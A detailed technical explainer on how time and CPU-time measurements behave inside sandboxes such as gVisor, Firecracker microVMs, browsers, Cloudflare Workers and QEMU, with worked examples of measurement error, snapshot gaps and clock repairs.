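gVisor's *calibrated_clock.go* (2018), also in a July 2024 version, derives the frequency from the oldest and newest samples it has kept. The lowest possible cycle count between them runs from the second TSC value of the old sample to the first value of the new one. The highest runs from the first value of the old sample to the second value of the new one. The Sentry divides both counts by the time that passed on the host's clock, and takes the midpoint.

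Suppose two samples are one second apart on a 2.5 GHz machine, and 200 cycles pass between the two TSC readings in each. The count between samples then lies between 2,499,999,800 and 2,500,000,200. The midpoint gives a frequency of 2.5 GHz, which is within 200 Hz of the true value. This error changes a measured second by at most 80 nanoseconds.

The Sentry calibrates the monotonic and realtime clocks separately, although Linux runs both at the same rate, according to a comment in the source. It repeats the calibration about once a second, so each clock keeps following the host, including the host's NTP corrections.

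Computing a frequency takes two samples, and a new clock starts with its ready flag unset. So for the first second or so of a sandbox's life, every clock read goes through a slower system call, and a short-lived sandbox may exit before this changes.

### What a correction does to a measured duration

At each update, the Sentry compares its clock with the host's. If the two disagree, it changes the frequency in the formula so that the clock runs slightly fast or slow and the error disappears by the next update, instead of setting the clock to the right time at once. According to gVisor's documentation of its *time* package, as of September 2025, the intended interval between updates is one second, and the largest error the Sentry will correct this way is a quarter of a second.

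Let E be the number of seconds by which the clock lags the host at an update. To catch up within one second, the clock has to run at 1 + E times the host's rate. After t seconds the remaining lag is

E × (1 − t).

The lag is zero after one second, as planned. If the next update comes late, the clock overshoots. It is ahead by half the original error after 1.5 seconds and by the full error after two. If updates are more than two seconds apart, the error grows with each correction. With updates every three seconds, a lag of 1 millisecond becomes a lead of 2 milliseconds, then a lag of 4 and a lead of 8. The error passes the quarter-second limit at the eighth update, 24 seconds after the start.

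The limit also bounds the error in a duration that a program measures during a correction. With an error just below 0.25 seconds, the clock can run at anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25 times the host's rate, so a 0.4-second sort that runs entirely within the correction can measure between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. A ten-second run that contains one full correction is off by at most 0.25 seconds, or 2.5%. Ratios can also be wrong, because the clock's rate changes between measurements. If a program times one of two equally fast functions during the correction and the other after it, the measured ratio can be 1.25.

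Errors close to that size should be very rare. Under normal conditions, the main cause of disagreement is NTP. If the host begins an NTP correction at the default maximum rate, gVisor's clock can be off by half a millisecond at the next update. Removing that error over one second changes the clock's rate by 0.05%, so the measured time for the 0.4-second sort is off by about 0.2 milliseconds. A larger error would require something like the Sentry getting no processor time for several seconds.

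When the error reaches a quarter of a second, the Sentry stops correcting it, discards its samples and restarts the calibration. Until the calibration finishes, it takes the time directly from the host. It does the same if it fails to read the host's clock or if a calculation overflows. Each time, it logs a warning that ends "Resetting clock; time may jump." If the clock was 0.3 seconds behind the host and the reset falls in the middle of the sort, a program can measure 0.7 seconds instead of 0.4. The only sign inside the program is an unusual result, but the sandbox's operator can find the warning in the Sentry's log, or check the metric that counts these resets, and discard the measurement.

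The calibrated clock was probably still part of gVisor in mid-2026. In May 2026, Good First Issue, a website that lists open-source tasks for new contributors, showed an open proposal to speed up the locking in one of the clock's functions.

### CPU time in whole ticks

Linux can account for CPU time in nanoseconds because the kernel controls when each thread starts and stops running. The Sentry doesn't have this information because the host kernel assigns the processors and does not notify the Sentry when it takes one away.

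gVisor's *task_sched.go*, in the December 2022 version that Debian 12 carries, estimates CPU time with a timer.

1. A loop in the Sentry sets a timer for one clock tick. When the timer fires, the loop sets it again and then adds one to a counter. The loop rests while no thread in the sandbox is running.
2. The Sentry keeps a state for each thread: running the program's code, running Sentry code on the program's behalf, waiting, or stopped.
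3. When a thread leaves one of the two running states, the Sentry charges it with the ticks that have passed since it entered that state. Ticks in the program's code count as user time, and ticks in the Sentry count as system time.
4. For `process_time()`, the Sentry adds up the ticks of all the process's threads, including those that have finished, and multiplies the total by the length of a tick.

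The file takes the tick length from a constant in gVisor's definitions of the Linux interface. In several places, Linux reports CPU time to programs in hundredths of a second, so the tick is most likely 10 milliseconds.

With a 10-millisecond tick, a 3-millisecond computation reads as either 0 or 10 milliseconds. If it starts at a random moment, it has a 3 in 10 chance of reading as 10, so the average over many trials is correct even though each reading is wrong. The 0.4-second sort gives 39 to 41 ticks, an error of up to 2.5%. A run has to last a full second to keep the error within 1%, as with any clock that moves in 10-millisecond steps. Repeating a 3-millisecond function 1,000 times between two readings still gives its CPU time per call to within 0.01 milliseconds.

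gVisor's CPU time accounting has changed since 2022. In the September 2025 index of the *kernel* package, the function that used to return a tick count now returns a time, and the structure that held each thread's tick counts is gone. The June 2025 documentation of *package ktime* includes a type of clock that moves only when other Sentry code advances it. A CPU clock of this type could still advance in whole ticks, but neither page establishes that it does.

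The probe for the effective resolution shows whether the Sentry in a given sandbox counts CPU time in ticks of 10 milliseconds. If it does, `observed_steps` with `time.process_time_ns` as its clock should return about 10,000,000 for both values and take two seconds to record 200 changes.

### Busy hosts and throttled sandboxes

The 2022 source also implies how the count behaves when the sandbox gets less processor time than it can use. The behavior described below is inferred from the code, with a 10-millisecond tick, rather than measured.

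A thread that the Sentry has marked as running may be waiting for a processor on the host. If another sandbox uses half of the core's time, a sort that needs 0.4 seconds of CPU time takes 0.8 seconds to finish. The thread stays marked as running throughout, so the Sentry counts up to 80 ticks, or 0.8 seconds, of CPU time, where Linux would have counted 0.4 seconds.

The overcount is larger when several threads share a core. If four threads share one core and each needs 0.1 seconds of CPU time, all four finish after roughly 0.4 seconds. Each is in the running state for most of that time, so the Sentry counts up to 40 ticks for each. `process_time()` can therefore return as much as 1.6 seconds for 0.4 seconds of work, and a program that divides this by the elapsed time to estimate how many processors it had will get four.

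Throttling affects the count differently because it stops the Sentry too. Suppose a CPU quota lets the whole sandbox run for 40 milliseconds and then stops it for 60. The timer comes due during the stop, but the loop can't run until the sandbox resumes, and then it adds only one tick, however long the stop was. The sort runs in ten bursts with nine stops between them, so it takes 0.94 seconds of elapsed time. Each burst collects four or five ticks, for a total of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The count therefore leaves out most of the stopped time, as CPU time should. It becomes inaccurate again with very short bursts, because a 4-millisecond burst may still collect a tick worth 10 milliseconds.

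The loop can also undercount. It sets the timer again only when it responds to the previous tick, so each late response delays all the ticks that follow. If the Sentry's own thread responds 2 milliseconds late each time, the ticks come 12 milliseconds apart, and the loop counts 33 of them for the sort.

| Situation | CPU time as the host counts it | Elapsed time | CPU time as the Sentry counts it |
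|---|---|---|---|
| The sort has a core to itself | 0.40 s | 0.40 s | 0.39–0.41 s |
| It gets half of a core | 0.40 s | 0.80 s | Up to 0.80 s |
| Four threads share the work and one core | 0.40 s | 0.40 s | Up to 1.60 s |
| A quota stops the sandbox for 60 of every 100 ms | 0.40 s | 0.94 s | 0.40–0.50 s |
| Every tick comes 2 ms late | 0.40 s | 0.40 s | About 0.33 s |

A program inside the sandbox has little to check these figures against. The CPU usage it can read for its control group, the Linux unit for limiting and accounting a set of processes, is the sum of the same per-thread statistics, as gVisor's *cpuacct.go* shows. The file `/proc/stat`, where Linux reports how busy each processor is, may contain only "a bunch of zeros", according to a February 2024 entry in gVisor's *Issues* list. Outside the sandbox, the host kernel accurately records the processor time that the Sentry and the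 program use together, and a grader can take its reference measurement from there. That time includes the Sentry's own work, which adds little for a sort but a lot for a program that makes many system calls.

### Profilers and CPU limits

A profiler can show which function uses the most time. Many profilers request a signal from the kernel after every millisecond of CPU time and record which function is running when it arrives. In the 2022 source, the Sentry checks these timers only when its CPU clock ticks, and it sends just one signal even if several periods have passed. A profiler that requests 1,000 signals a second therefore gets at most 100.

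The proportions remain usable if the run is long enough, because a function that takes 60% of the time still receives about 60% of the signals. Absolute times are wrong, because a profiler that multiplies the number of signals by one millisecond reports a tenth of the true CPU time.

Limits on a process's CPU time use the same count. With the four threads on one core, the Sentry would kill a program with a ten-second limit after 2.5 seconds of actual processor time. An evaluation that sets such a limit could wrongly conclude that the program is too slow.

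### What a system call costs

Programs that make many system calls run more slowly in gVisor. The clocks correctly measure the extra elapsed time, but a grader who runs the same program outside gVisor will not see it.

In a blog post about gVisor's use at the Chinese company Ant, gVisor (2021) put the overhead of intercepting a system call at about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. Adin Scannell gave an older, lower estimate for the KVM platform, a switching time of hundreds of nanoseconds, in reply to Izi's *Performance of gvisor* (2018). Both figures predate systrap. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) presents that platform's results as charts of whole benchmarks, not as time per call. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) found gVisor slower than the competing sandbox Edera on every system call it tested, though the paper comes from Edera's makers.

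A program can easily measure how long a system call takes in the environment where it runs. Python's `os.getppid()` makes one very short system call, so timing 100,000 of these and dividing by 100,000 gives the time per call, plus some tens of nanoseconds for Python itself. If each call takes 800 nanoseconds, the test takes about 80 milliseconds.

With the 2021 figures, each call takes 730 nanoseconds longer in gVisor than on Linux. If the sort makes 100 calls, it takes 73 microseconds (0.02%) longer. A program that reads a file in a million pieces takes 0.73 seconds longer, so if it took 0.5 seconds outside gVisor, it takes 1.23 seconds inside.

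The difference in system call time can change which of two programs is faster. Suppose program A takes 0.30 seconds outside the sandbox and makes 1,000 system calls, while program B takes 0.20 seconds and makes 400,000. Inside gVisor, A still takes 0.30 seconds, but B takes 0.49. A model that measures carefully in the sandbox will correctly report that A is faster there, but a grader using a reference measurement from an ordinary Linux machine will mark the answer wrong.

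The *Performance Guide* reports the largest slowdowns in programs that do so little work per request that system calls dominate their running time, such as Redis (an in-memory database), small web services and web servers that deliver small files. Opening a file can also be slow because the request may have to go to the Gofer, a separate process that handles files outside the sandbox. The guide reports little effect on programs that mostly compute, such as neural network training, or on video conversion. However, its measurements used ptrace. Zach Koopmans of the gVisor project told Junior (2026), in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, that they were about six years old and that systrap performs much better. The same kinds of program should still slow down, since systrap still intercepts every call, but the slowdown will be smaller.

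Junior wrote because a disk benchmark ran five to six times better in gVisor than in an ordinary container. Koopmans replied that something had to be wrong with the test. So a surprising disk result in a sandbox is weak evidence about the disk until someone checks what the benchmark measured.

gVisor's file-access overhead slows a Python evaluation mostly at startup, when the interpreter opens many files to load its modules. Timing the command `python sort.py` from a shell includes startup. Calling `perf_counter()` immediately before and after the sort excludes it, and the result should be close to the time on the same processor without gVisor.

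The *Performance Guide* gives no figure for reading a clock. The vDSO route does nearly the same work as Linux's, so a read should take tens of nanoseconds. Reading CPU time requires the Sentry and, going by the 2021 figure, takes nearly a microsecond, about seven times as long as Simpson and colleagues measured on Linux. A benchmark that calls `process_time()` around every call of a 2-microsecond function adds close to half of the function's running time, and with 10-millisecond ticks almost all of the durations it measures are zero.

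### Checkpoint and restore

gVisor can write the complete state of a sandbox to a file, called a checkpoint, and continue from it later, possibly on another machine. Providers can use this to start many sandboxes from one prepared state. A program that is in the middle of a measurement at the time of the checkpoint gets different answers from different clocks.

The monotonic clock includes the time between checkpoint and restore. According to a comment in *sys_time.go*, this is one reason gVisor treats the boot-time clock as the same clock, since gVisor has no suspended state and the gap between saving and restoring is the closest equivalent. If the Sentry saves a sandbox in the middle of the 0.4-second sort and restores it an hour later, `perf_counter()` measures 3,600.4 seconds. By contrast, the clocks in a virtual machine that QEMU saves to a file don't count the hour.

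CPU time should not include the gap. In the 2022 source, the tick counts are part of the saved state, and no ticks occur while the sandbox exists only as a file, so `process_time()` still shows about 0.4 seconds for the sort. A program that spent the hour waiting could also show a duration of an hour and a CPU time of 0.4 seconds, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that a restore took place.

The Sentry pauses its timers while it writes a checkpoint and resumes them afterwards. Since the monotonic clock includes the gap, a one-second sleep that the checkpoint interrupts should end as soon as the sandbox is running again.

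The measured length of the gap is probably only as accurate as the hosts' calendar clocks. The monotonic clocks of two machines start from unrelated points, so the date and time are the only common reference. If the second host's calendar clock is 0.2 seconds ahead of the first's, the measured gap would be 0.2 seconds too long.

According to gVisor's *vdso.go* (2018), the record that manages the vDSO's parameter page is part of the saved state. Its base cycle count is useless on another machine, where the TSC has an unrelated value, so the Sentry has to calibrate again. Clock reads in the first second or so after a restore will therefore most likely use system calls, as they do in a new sandbox. A program that measures the cost of reading the clock should wait a few seconds after the restore. The extra microsecond makes no difference for the sort, and a measurement that starts and ends after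 the restore does not include the gap.

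## Clocks in Firecracker across boots, pauses and snapshots

Firecracker is a program from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs microVMs on KVM. Like gVisor, it can save a running sandbox to files and resume it hours later, but it handles the gap differently. By default, a restored guest's monotonic clock and calendar clock both continue from where they were when the guest stopped. Durations that a program measures after the restore are correct, but the calendar clock is behind until something corrects it.

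### Boot and drift

A microVM has its own Linux kernel, so programs read the time through the vDSO as usual. On x86, the kernel's clock source is kvm-clock or the TSC, chosen as in any KVM guest. On Arm, it uses the processor's architectural timer instead. Firecracker emulates very few devices and offers neither an HPET nor an ACPI timer, so the guest can't fall back on those slower clocks.

The guest kernel gets the date from the host once, at boot. *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications* (Orlenko, 2026) describes how the date then drifts on Prisma's hosting service, which runs customers' programs in Firecracker. The guest calculates calendar time by adding a fixed offset to its monotonic clock. The host's NTP corrections do not reach the running guest, so its date drifts at the rate of the host's uncorrected hardware.

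To measure this drift, Prisma kept one microVM running for about six hours and sampled its clock every five minutes. On that one machine, at one company, the clock drifted by 13.75 milliseconds an hour (3.82 parts per million), or about a second every 73 hours. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock*, a specification for a virtual clock device, gives a general tolerance of about 50 parts per million for such counters. At that rate, a clock would be off by a second after 5.6 hours.

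Drift at these rates hardly affects measured durations. The wall clock in a freshly booted sandbox that runs for an hour also stays within a fifth of a second of the correct time, if the host's clock was right at boot.

### Pausing without a snapshot

The operator pauses a microVM by sending a command to Firecracker's control interface. Firecracker then stops the virtual processors, and no code runs in the guest until the operator resumes the microVM.

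The host's TSC keeps counting during the pause, and so does the guest's, because it is the host's TSC with a constant adjustment. After a ten-second pause, the guest's monotonic clock should have advanced ten seconds and its date should still be correct. If the pause interrupts the sort, the time measured with `perf_counter()` includes those ten seconds.

CPU time may include the pause too. According to *UPSTREAM*, a patch to Google's virtual machine program crosvm, Linux uses kvm-clock as its scheduling clock even when the TSC is the main clock source. The kernel calculates CPU time from that clock. If the sort was running on a processor when the pause began, the guest kernel has no record of it stopping and can count the full ten seconds as the sort's CPU time.

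### Snapshot and restore

Firecracker's documentation describes the procedure, which works as follows.

1. The operator pauses the microVM.
2. On a second command, Firecracker writes two files. One contains the guest's memory. The other contains the state of the virtual hardware, including the part that KVM maintains, such as the TSC value of each virtual processor. The operator has to copy any disk files separately.
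3. The original microVM can now resume or shut down.
4. Later, a new Firecracker process loads the two files and gives KVM the saved hardware state.
5. The restored guest stays paused until the operator resumes it, unless the load command asked for an immediate start.

The memory file includes the data the guest kernel uses to compute the time, such as the offset between monotonic and calendar time. It also includes programs' variables, such as a clock reading taken at the start of a measurement. Because the counter resumes from its saved value, every clock derived from it resumes from its value at the snapshot. The documentation warns of this for the calendar clock and advises users to set that clock from inside the guest.

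For several years, the monotonic clock in many guests jumped forward on restore by the time since the snapshot. The bug affected guests that used kvm-clock as their clock source on x86 hosts with Linux 5.16 or later. Firecracker's release notes list a fix in version 1.16.0, from June 2026. Version 1.14.4 had received the same fix in April.

The jump comes from a KVM feature that Upton contributed. The program that manages a guest can give KVM the calendar time at which it saved the clock, and KVM then advances kvm-clock by the time elapsed since then. The jump was most likely an unintended effect of Firecracker passing this value along with the rest of the saved clock data. It now happens only if the operator sets `clock_realtime` in the load command. The setting should not affect a guest that uses the TSC as its clock source, because it changes only kvm-clock.

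When the feature was proposed, Gleixner objected that a monotonic clock that jumps forward sets off timeouts and watchdogs. Linux developers had once changed the monotonic clock to include time spent suspended, but they reverted the change within three weeks. An evaluation could run into the same problem. Suppose a test script inside the sandbox allows a program ten minutes, and the snapshot happens five seconds into the run. If the clock jumps by three hours on restore, the script kills the program immediately.

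A restore can also disrupt timers even when the clocks are correct. In a bug that Firecracker's developers described, one virtual processor received no timer interrupts after a restore until something rewrote its timer register, for instance by setting the system time. They believed that an interrupt was lost while Firecracker took the snapshot. The restored guest could refuse SSH connections, and a sleep on the affected processor might never end. To remedy this, the developers changed the saved register so that the interrupt fires after the restore.

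The first run after a restore may also be slow because Firecracker loads each page of the memory file only when the guest first accesses it. A 40-megabyte list that was already in memory at the snapshot fills about 10,000 pages of 4 kilobytes. If each page takes 20 microseconds to load, the first sort of that list takes 0.2 seconds longer than the second. The clock measures both runs correctly, so a program meant to measure the sort's usual speed should discard the first run.

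### How the guest learns that it was stopped

Linux has a watchdog that issues a "soft lockup" warning if one task occupies a processor for too long, by default about 20 seconds. After a long pause, a guest's clock shows that much time has passed without any other task running. The watchdog avoids a false alarm by checking whether the host stopped the virtual machine before it issues a warning, as a comment in Mladek's change to its code explains.

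The guest-stopped notice is a single bit in the kvm-clock structure. Munson (2012) added a command to KVM, `KVM_KVMCLOCK_CTRL`, that lets a program like Firecracker request the notice. KVM records the request in its own data and writes the bit to the guest's memory only when it next updates the guest's clock.

Firecracker used to issue the command just after pausing. This worked if the same microVM resumed, because KVM still had the request and set the bit at the next clock update. It could fail with a snapshot, as Itazuri explained in *fix* (2025). If Firecracker saved the memory before KVM updated the guest's clock, the file did not contain the bit, and the request stayed in the old microVM's KVM data. The restored guest therefore did not see the bit, and its watchdog reported soft lockups.

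Itazuri moved the command from after the pause to just before the resume, so that KVM records the request for whichever microVM is about to run, whether after an ordinary pause or a restore. The false alarms probably also depended on the forward jump that Firecracker's developers fixed in 2026, since a clock that continues from its saved value leaves no gap for the watchdog to detect.

The notice is of little use to a program that measures time. It does not include the length of the stop, and the guest kernel clears it after reading it. Firecracker also requests it only on x86, and if the request fails, it just logs a warning.

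### A timer that spans a three-hour gap

Suppose a program starts a timer at 11:59:50. The operator snapshots the sandbox at 12:00:00 and restores it at 15:00:00, and the program reads the timer at 15:00:05. By then, 3 hours and 15 seconds have elapsed, but the sandbox has run for only 15 seconds.

| Setup | Monotonic clock measures | Calendar clock reads at the end | Calendar clock measures |
|---|---|---|---|
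| Fixed Firecracker version, no repair | 15 s | 12:00:05 | 15 s |
| Fixed version, date set right after the restore | 15 s | 15:00:05 | 10,815 s |
| Fixed version, kvm-clock guest, `clock_realtime` on | 10,815 s | 15:00:05 | 10,815 s |
| Version with the bug, Linux 5.16+ host, kvm-clock guest | 10,815 s | 15:00:05 | 10,815 s |

In the first setup, no clock in the guest gives the correct elapsed time or the correct date. The boot-time clock also measures 15 seconds, because it includes suspended time only when the guest kernel carried out the suspension. Since the two clocks agree, a program without outside information has no sign that they are wrong.

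In the second setup, the calendar clock correctly gives the elapsed time, and the monotonic clock correctly gives how long the sandbox ran. The difference between them, 10,800 seconds, is the length of the gap. But a program can't use this difference alone to confirm that there was a gap, because the same difference appears when someone corrects a date that was wrong for another reason.

The last two setups give the right elapsed time on both clocks, to within the accuracy of the hosts' calendar clocks. They suit questions about elapsed time but not benchmarks, because nothing shows that the program wasn't running for three hours. If the program kept one processor busy whenever it ran, its CPU time is 15 seconds in the first two setups but may be three hours more in the last two, for the same reason as after an ordinary pause.

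A provider can also restore one snapshot many times. If it prepares a sandbox on Monday and restores a hundred copies on Friday, they all start with Monday's date unless something corrects their clocks. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes a service that does this, Lambda MicroVMs, which takes a Firecracker snapshot of the running application when the customer builds an image. Even with a corrected clock, a process that stored the date in a variable at startup still has the build date.

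### Failures that users reported

Fly.io, a hosting company, runs its customers' programs in Firecracker microVMs, and its support forum contains several reports of wrong clocks. The earliest, *clock drift* (2021), includes time-synchronization output from 1 November that shows the guest's clock running 1.159 seconds ahead. Restarting the application did not help.

Someone replying on behalf of Fly.io said that the company's startup program set each microVM's clock every 15 seconds. A clock within the usual tolerance of 50 parts per million would take more than six hours to drift by 1.159 seconds. So either the updates weren't working, or they copied a wrong time from the host, as the user suspected. The user later confirmed that the clock was right again, but nobody in the thread identified the cause.

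Suspension produces much larger errors. *Outdated System Time after Suspension* (2025) contains log lines from 18 April 2025 in which Fly.io recorded a machine's suspension at 18:20:32. At 18:54:07, after the machine had resumed, the guest's clock read 18:20:26, almost 34 minutes behind. Readings two and four seconds later showed the clock advancing at the correct rate, so it would have timed a sort correctly despite giving the wrong time of day.

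The user noticed the problem because the application failed to decode a login token. Such tokens often include a time before which they are not valid, so a server whose clock reads 18:20 rejects a token that another machine issued at 18:54. In *Auto-suspend results in JWT error*, another customer describes this same check failing after a resume.

In an undated thread, *VMs booting with outdated system time after suspension*, a customer reports that signature failures affected every request until the clock resynchronized. That customer went back to stopping the machine fully, so it boots fresh each time. The customer with the token error found that this fixed their problem too.

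### Repairing the calendar clock

Firecracker's FAQ recommends running NTP in the guest as the standard fix for clock drift, but NTP requires a network connection, which many evaluation sandboxes lack. Orlenko puts a quick but possibly inaccurate exchange with a time server at around 50 milliseconds, and a careful synchronization takes several exchanges.

After a restore, the program that corrects the clock must be allowed to make a large jump, because removing a three-hour error gradually would take 250 days at NTP's usual limit of half a millisecond per second. The jump doesn't affect the monotonic clock, but it distorts any duration that a program is measuring with `time()` at that moment.

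For large numbers of microVMs, the FAQ suggests a clock device that KVM provides, usually `/dev/ptp0` in the guest. The guest can read the host's calendar time from it without network traffic. Red Hat's *KVM Guest Timing Management* gives the device's accuracy as better than a microsecond relative to the host, compared with tens of microseconds for network protocols in KVM guests. On 20 April 2025, a participant in the Fly.io thread found the device accurate while the guest's own clock was five minutes and six seconds slow. Only root could read the device there, so a program without root access in a similar sandbox could not use it to check the date.

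The `/dev/ptp0` device does not change the guest's clock, so a program has to read the device and apply the correction. At Prisma, the program that launches the customer's application does this. It reads the guest's calendar clock, then the host's time from `/dev/ptp0`, then the guest's clock again, and moves the guest's clock by the difference. If the two guest readings are 12:00:05.000000 and 12:00:05.000004 and the host's time is 15:00:05.000010, subtracting the midpoint of the guest readings from the host's time gives a correction of 10,800.000008 seconds, with an uncertainty of 2 microseconds. If the platform suspends the microVM between the readings and the correction, the correction is out of date when the launcher applies it.

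Alternatively, the host can send the time to an agent inside the guest. The agent in microsandbox, a tool for running code in microVMs, sets the calendar clock this way after a suspension and ignores small differences. With any agent, programs can briefly read the old date after the resume, until the agent corrects the clock. In *"suspend" vs "stop"*, a Fly.io customer believed that the company was working on the problem but still saw a lag in tests.

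Setting `clock_realtime` avoids this interval, because KVM advances the clock before the guest runs. But it also makes the monotonic clock jump, which may cause timeouts.

The VMClock device is meant to remove most of this work. The host measures the counter's rate and writes it to memory the guest can read, along with a reference time and the counter's value at that time. The guest computes the true time from these the same way the vDSO does. The host can also supply error bounds for the reference time and the rate. If these are 1 microsecond and 0.1 parts per million, the time ten seconds later is correct to within 2 microseconds, and a program could report that bound with its answer.

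VMClock also has two fields that signal interruptions. One changes when something may have disturbed the counter, such as a move to another host. The other changes after the VM is cloned or restored from a snapshot, but not after an ordinary pause. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies an older device that signals only cloning and snapshot restores.

Firecracker so far implements only the signals. Firecracker 1.15.0, released in March 2026, added the device without any information that would help a guest set its clocks, and Orlenko still called the implementation partial in late June. The Linux kernel (2026) now supports the restore counter and can pass notifications on to programs. A program running on a recent kernel can therefore detect a restore, but it still needs another source for the length of the gap.

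### Cloud Hypervisor, crosvm and Kata Containers

According to the code change *vmm*, Cloud Hypervisor, another program that runs virtual machines on KVM, saves kvm-clock even for a plain pause, clears the flags that came with it, and sets the clock again on resume. Bradford (2021), in *vmm*, simplified the code so that snapshots and live migration handle the saved clock in the same way. Durations measured with kvm-clock in a Cloud Hypervisor guest should therefore exclude the pause, whereas those in a Firecracker guest include it. The Cloud Hypervisor guest's calendar clock falls behind by the length of the pause.

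crosvm's *Architecture* describes that program's snapshots as highly experimental and unsupported. Its developers found that kvm-clock fell back to zero after a restore unless crosvm set it explicitly. For suspensions, crosvm has a separate virtual device that leaves the suspended time out of the monotonic clock and adds it to the boot-time clock. A program in such a guest can subtract one clock from the other to find out how long the suspension lasted, without needing the correct date.

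Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines, so an apparently ordinary container can have a virtual machine's clock problems. Red Hat, which sells a product based on Kata, recorded a customer complaint that time in the containers ran ahead or behind even though the physical host was correctly synchronized. Red Hat fixed this by synchronizing the virtual machine's clock with the host's, and reported no further drift.

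## Coarse, frozen and simulated clocks

In virtual machines and gVisor, clocks differ from elapsed time mostly as a side effect of the sandbox's design. Other clocks are designed to advance only in large steps, stop while a program computes, or show a time that an emulator calculates. A loop that takes exactly 3 milliseconds on an ordinary machine has a different measured time under each of these three designs.

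### Coarse clocks on Linux

Linux has two coarse clocks, `CLOCK_REALTIME_COARSE` and `CLOCK_MONOTONIC_COARSE`. The Linux manual page recommends them for programs that need very fast timestamps but not fine-grained ones. A server that timestamps every log line might use one. A coarse read skips the hardware counter and returns the time of the kernel's latest update, which normally happens once per timer tick. The clock therefore advances in steps of 4 milliseconds on a kernel with 250 ticks a second and 1 millisecond on one with 1,000.

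Red Hat's *Chapter 31. Application timestamping* gives the coarse clocks a resolution of 1 millisecond and says they don't record shorter intervals, but a shorter interval measures a full millisecond if the clock steps during it. `clock_getres` is more useful for these clocks because it returns the length of a tick, rather than the one nanosecond it returns for ordinary clocks.

A Python program is unlikely to read a coarse clock by accident, because the `time` module has no named constant for either one. The program has to call `clock_gettime()` with the clock's number, which is 6 for the monotonic version.

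On a clock with a 4-millisecond step, the 3-millisecond loop measures as 4 milliseconds three times in four and as 0 otherwise. Timing many loops together reduces the error. 134 loops take 402 milliseconds, which the clock measures as 400 or 404, giving 2.99 or 3.01 milliseconds per loop.

A program can also measure a fraction of a step. It waits until the clock changes, runs the loop once, and counts how many times it can read the clock before the next change. If 40,000 reads normally fill a 4-millisecond step and the program counts 10,000, a quarter of the step was left, so the loop took 3 milliseconds.

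### Browsers and WebAssembly

Browsers make their clocks coarse for security, mainly because of Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018. Modern processors execute some instructions ahead of time on a guess, and a Spectre attack makes the processor use secret data in those instructions. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the data it loaded stays in its cache. Reading a value takes a few nanoseconds from the cache and around a hundred from main memory, so an attacker who times memory accesses can work out the secret. A clock that advances in 100-microsecond steps can't reliably show that difference in a single measurement.

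W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2026) is the draft standard for `performance.now()`, the JavaScript function for measuring durations. The March edition requires the clock to advance in steps of at least 100 microseconds, or at least 5 microseconds on cross-origin isolated pages, which the browser separates from other sites' data. Browsers may use larger steps and may add jitter, which randomly shifts when the clock advances.

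Since version 91, Chrome's timers have had a resolution of 100 microseconds, or 5 microseconds on cross-origin isolated pages, according to Chrome for Developers' *Aligning timers with cross origin isolation restrictions*. A developer gives Firefox's default as 1 millisecond with jitter in the Mozilla bug report *resist-fingerprinting makes it hard to have smooth (60hz) animations*. Safari's engine, WebKit, also had a 1-millisecond step in March 2021, when a developer responding to WebKit's *Request for position* rejected a change to 100 microseconds. The developer wrote that WebKit's research had found 100 microseconds too fine to stop Spectre, but declined to give details. WebKit had coarsened its clock to 100 microseconds before Spectre was known, because of other timing attacks.

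The table shows how these steps affect the loop. The browser rows allow for jitter, which can make each reading up to one step early or late, and a measured duration wrong by up to two steps.

| Clock | Step | What one 3 ms loop measures | Loops between two readings for an error within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux coarse clock, 250 ticks a second | 4 ms | 0 or 4 ms | 134 |
| Linux coarse clock, 1,000 ticks a second | 1 ms | 3 ms, rarely 2 or 4 | 34 |
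| Firefox, and Safari as of 2021 | 1 ms | 2 to 4 ms | 67 |
| Chrome | 100 µs | 2.9 to 3.1 ms | 7 |
| Chrome, cross-origin isolated page | 5 µs | 2.995 to 3.005 ms | 1 |

The W3C acknowledges that an attacker may still obtain fine-grained timings from a coarse browser clock by repeating an operation and analysing the results statistically. A benchmark can use the same method, so the coarse clock makes fine-grained measurement slower but doesn't prevent it.

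WebAssembly has no instruction for reading a clock, so a program compiled to it has to call a clock function that its host provides. In a browser page, Pyodide's clocks can't be finer than the browser's. W3C's limits don't apply to stand-alone engines such as Wasmtime, which generally pass on the operating system's clock at full resolution, but whoever builds the sandbox can substitute a coarser clock or a constant. A program therefore has to measure the effective resolution rather than infer it from the runtime.

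### Clocks that stop during computation

Cloudflare Workers hosts and runs customers' JavaScript and WebAssembly programs on V8, the engine that Chrome uses. According to Cloudflare's *Performance and timers*, `performance.now()` and `Date.now()` in a deployed program currently advance only after input or output (I/O), such as a network request or a read from storage. Until then, both keep returning the time of the last I/O. Cloudflare gives Spectre as the reason. In its example, timing a loop with a million passes gives exactly 0.

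The 3-millisecond loop also measures 0. If the program runs it 1,000 times between two readings, three seconds pass and the measured time is still 0. Repetition works with a coarse clock because a long enough run includes some steps, but computation never advances this clock. A program that loops until the clock changes, as in the method for measuring fractions of a step, will run until the platform stops it.

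A program can get around this with I/O. Suppose a network request takes 20 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The program makes a request, reads the clock, runs the 3-millisecond loop, makes another request and reads the clock again. By Cloudflare's rule, the two readings should differ by about 23 milliseconds, the time taken by the loop and the second request. Subtracting a measurement made without the loop leaves 3 milliseconds on average, but with a standard deviation of about 7 milliseconds, more than twice the loop's duration. If the program instead runs the loop 1,000 times between the requests, dividing the result by 1,000 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.007 milliseconds per loop.

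This requires a sandbox that permits I/O and three seconds of computation. Without any I/O, the program can't measure the loop's duration, and the correct answer is to say so. Questions about the date can still be answered, because the calendar clock is wrong only by the time since the last I/O.

In local development, unlike in deployment, Cloudflare's timers advance even without I/O. The same program can therefore report 3 milliseconds in a local test and 0 once deployed. The documentation recommends measuring heavy computation locally.

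### Time computed from executed instructions

QEMU can manage KVM guests, but it can also emulate a processor entirely in software. QEMU's *TCG Instruction Counting* describes an optional mode for such emulation, called icount, in which the guest's time depends on how many instructions it has executed. With a fixed rate, the formula is

virtual time = number of instructions × 2^N nanoseconds,

where the operator chooses N. Zephyr Project's *CONFIG_QEMU_ICOUNT_SHIFT* gives a default of 5 for the emulated x86 boards of Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. Each instruction then takes 32 nanoseconds of virtual time.

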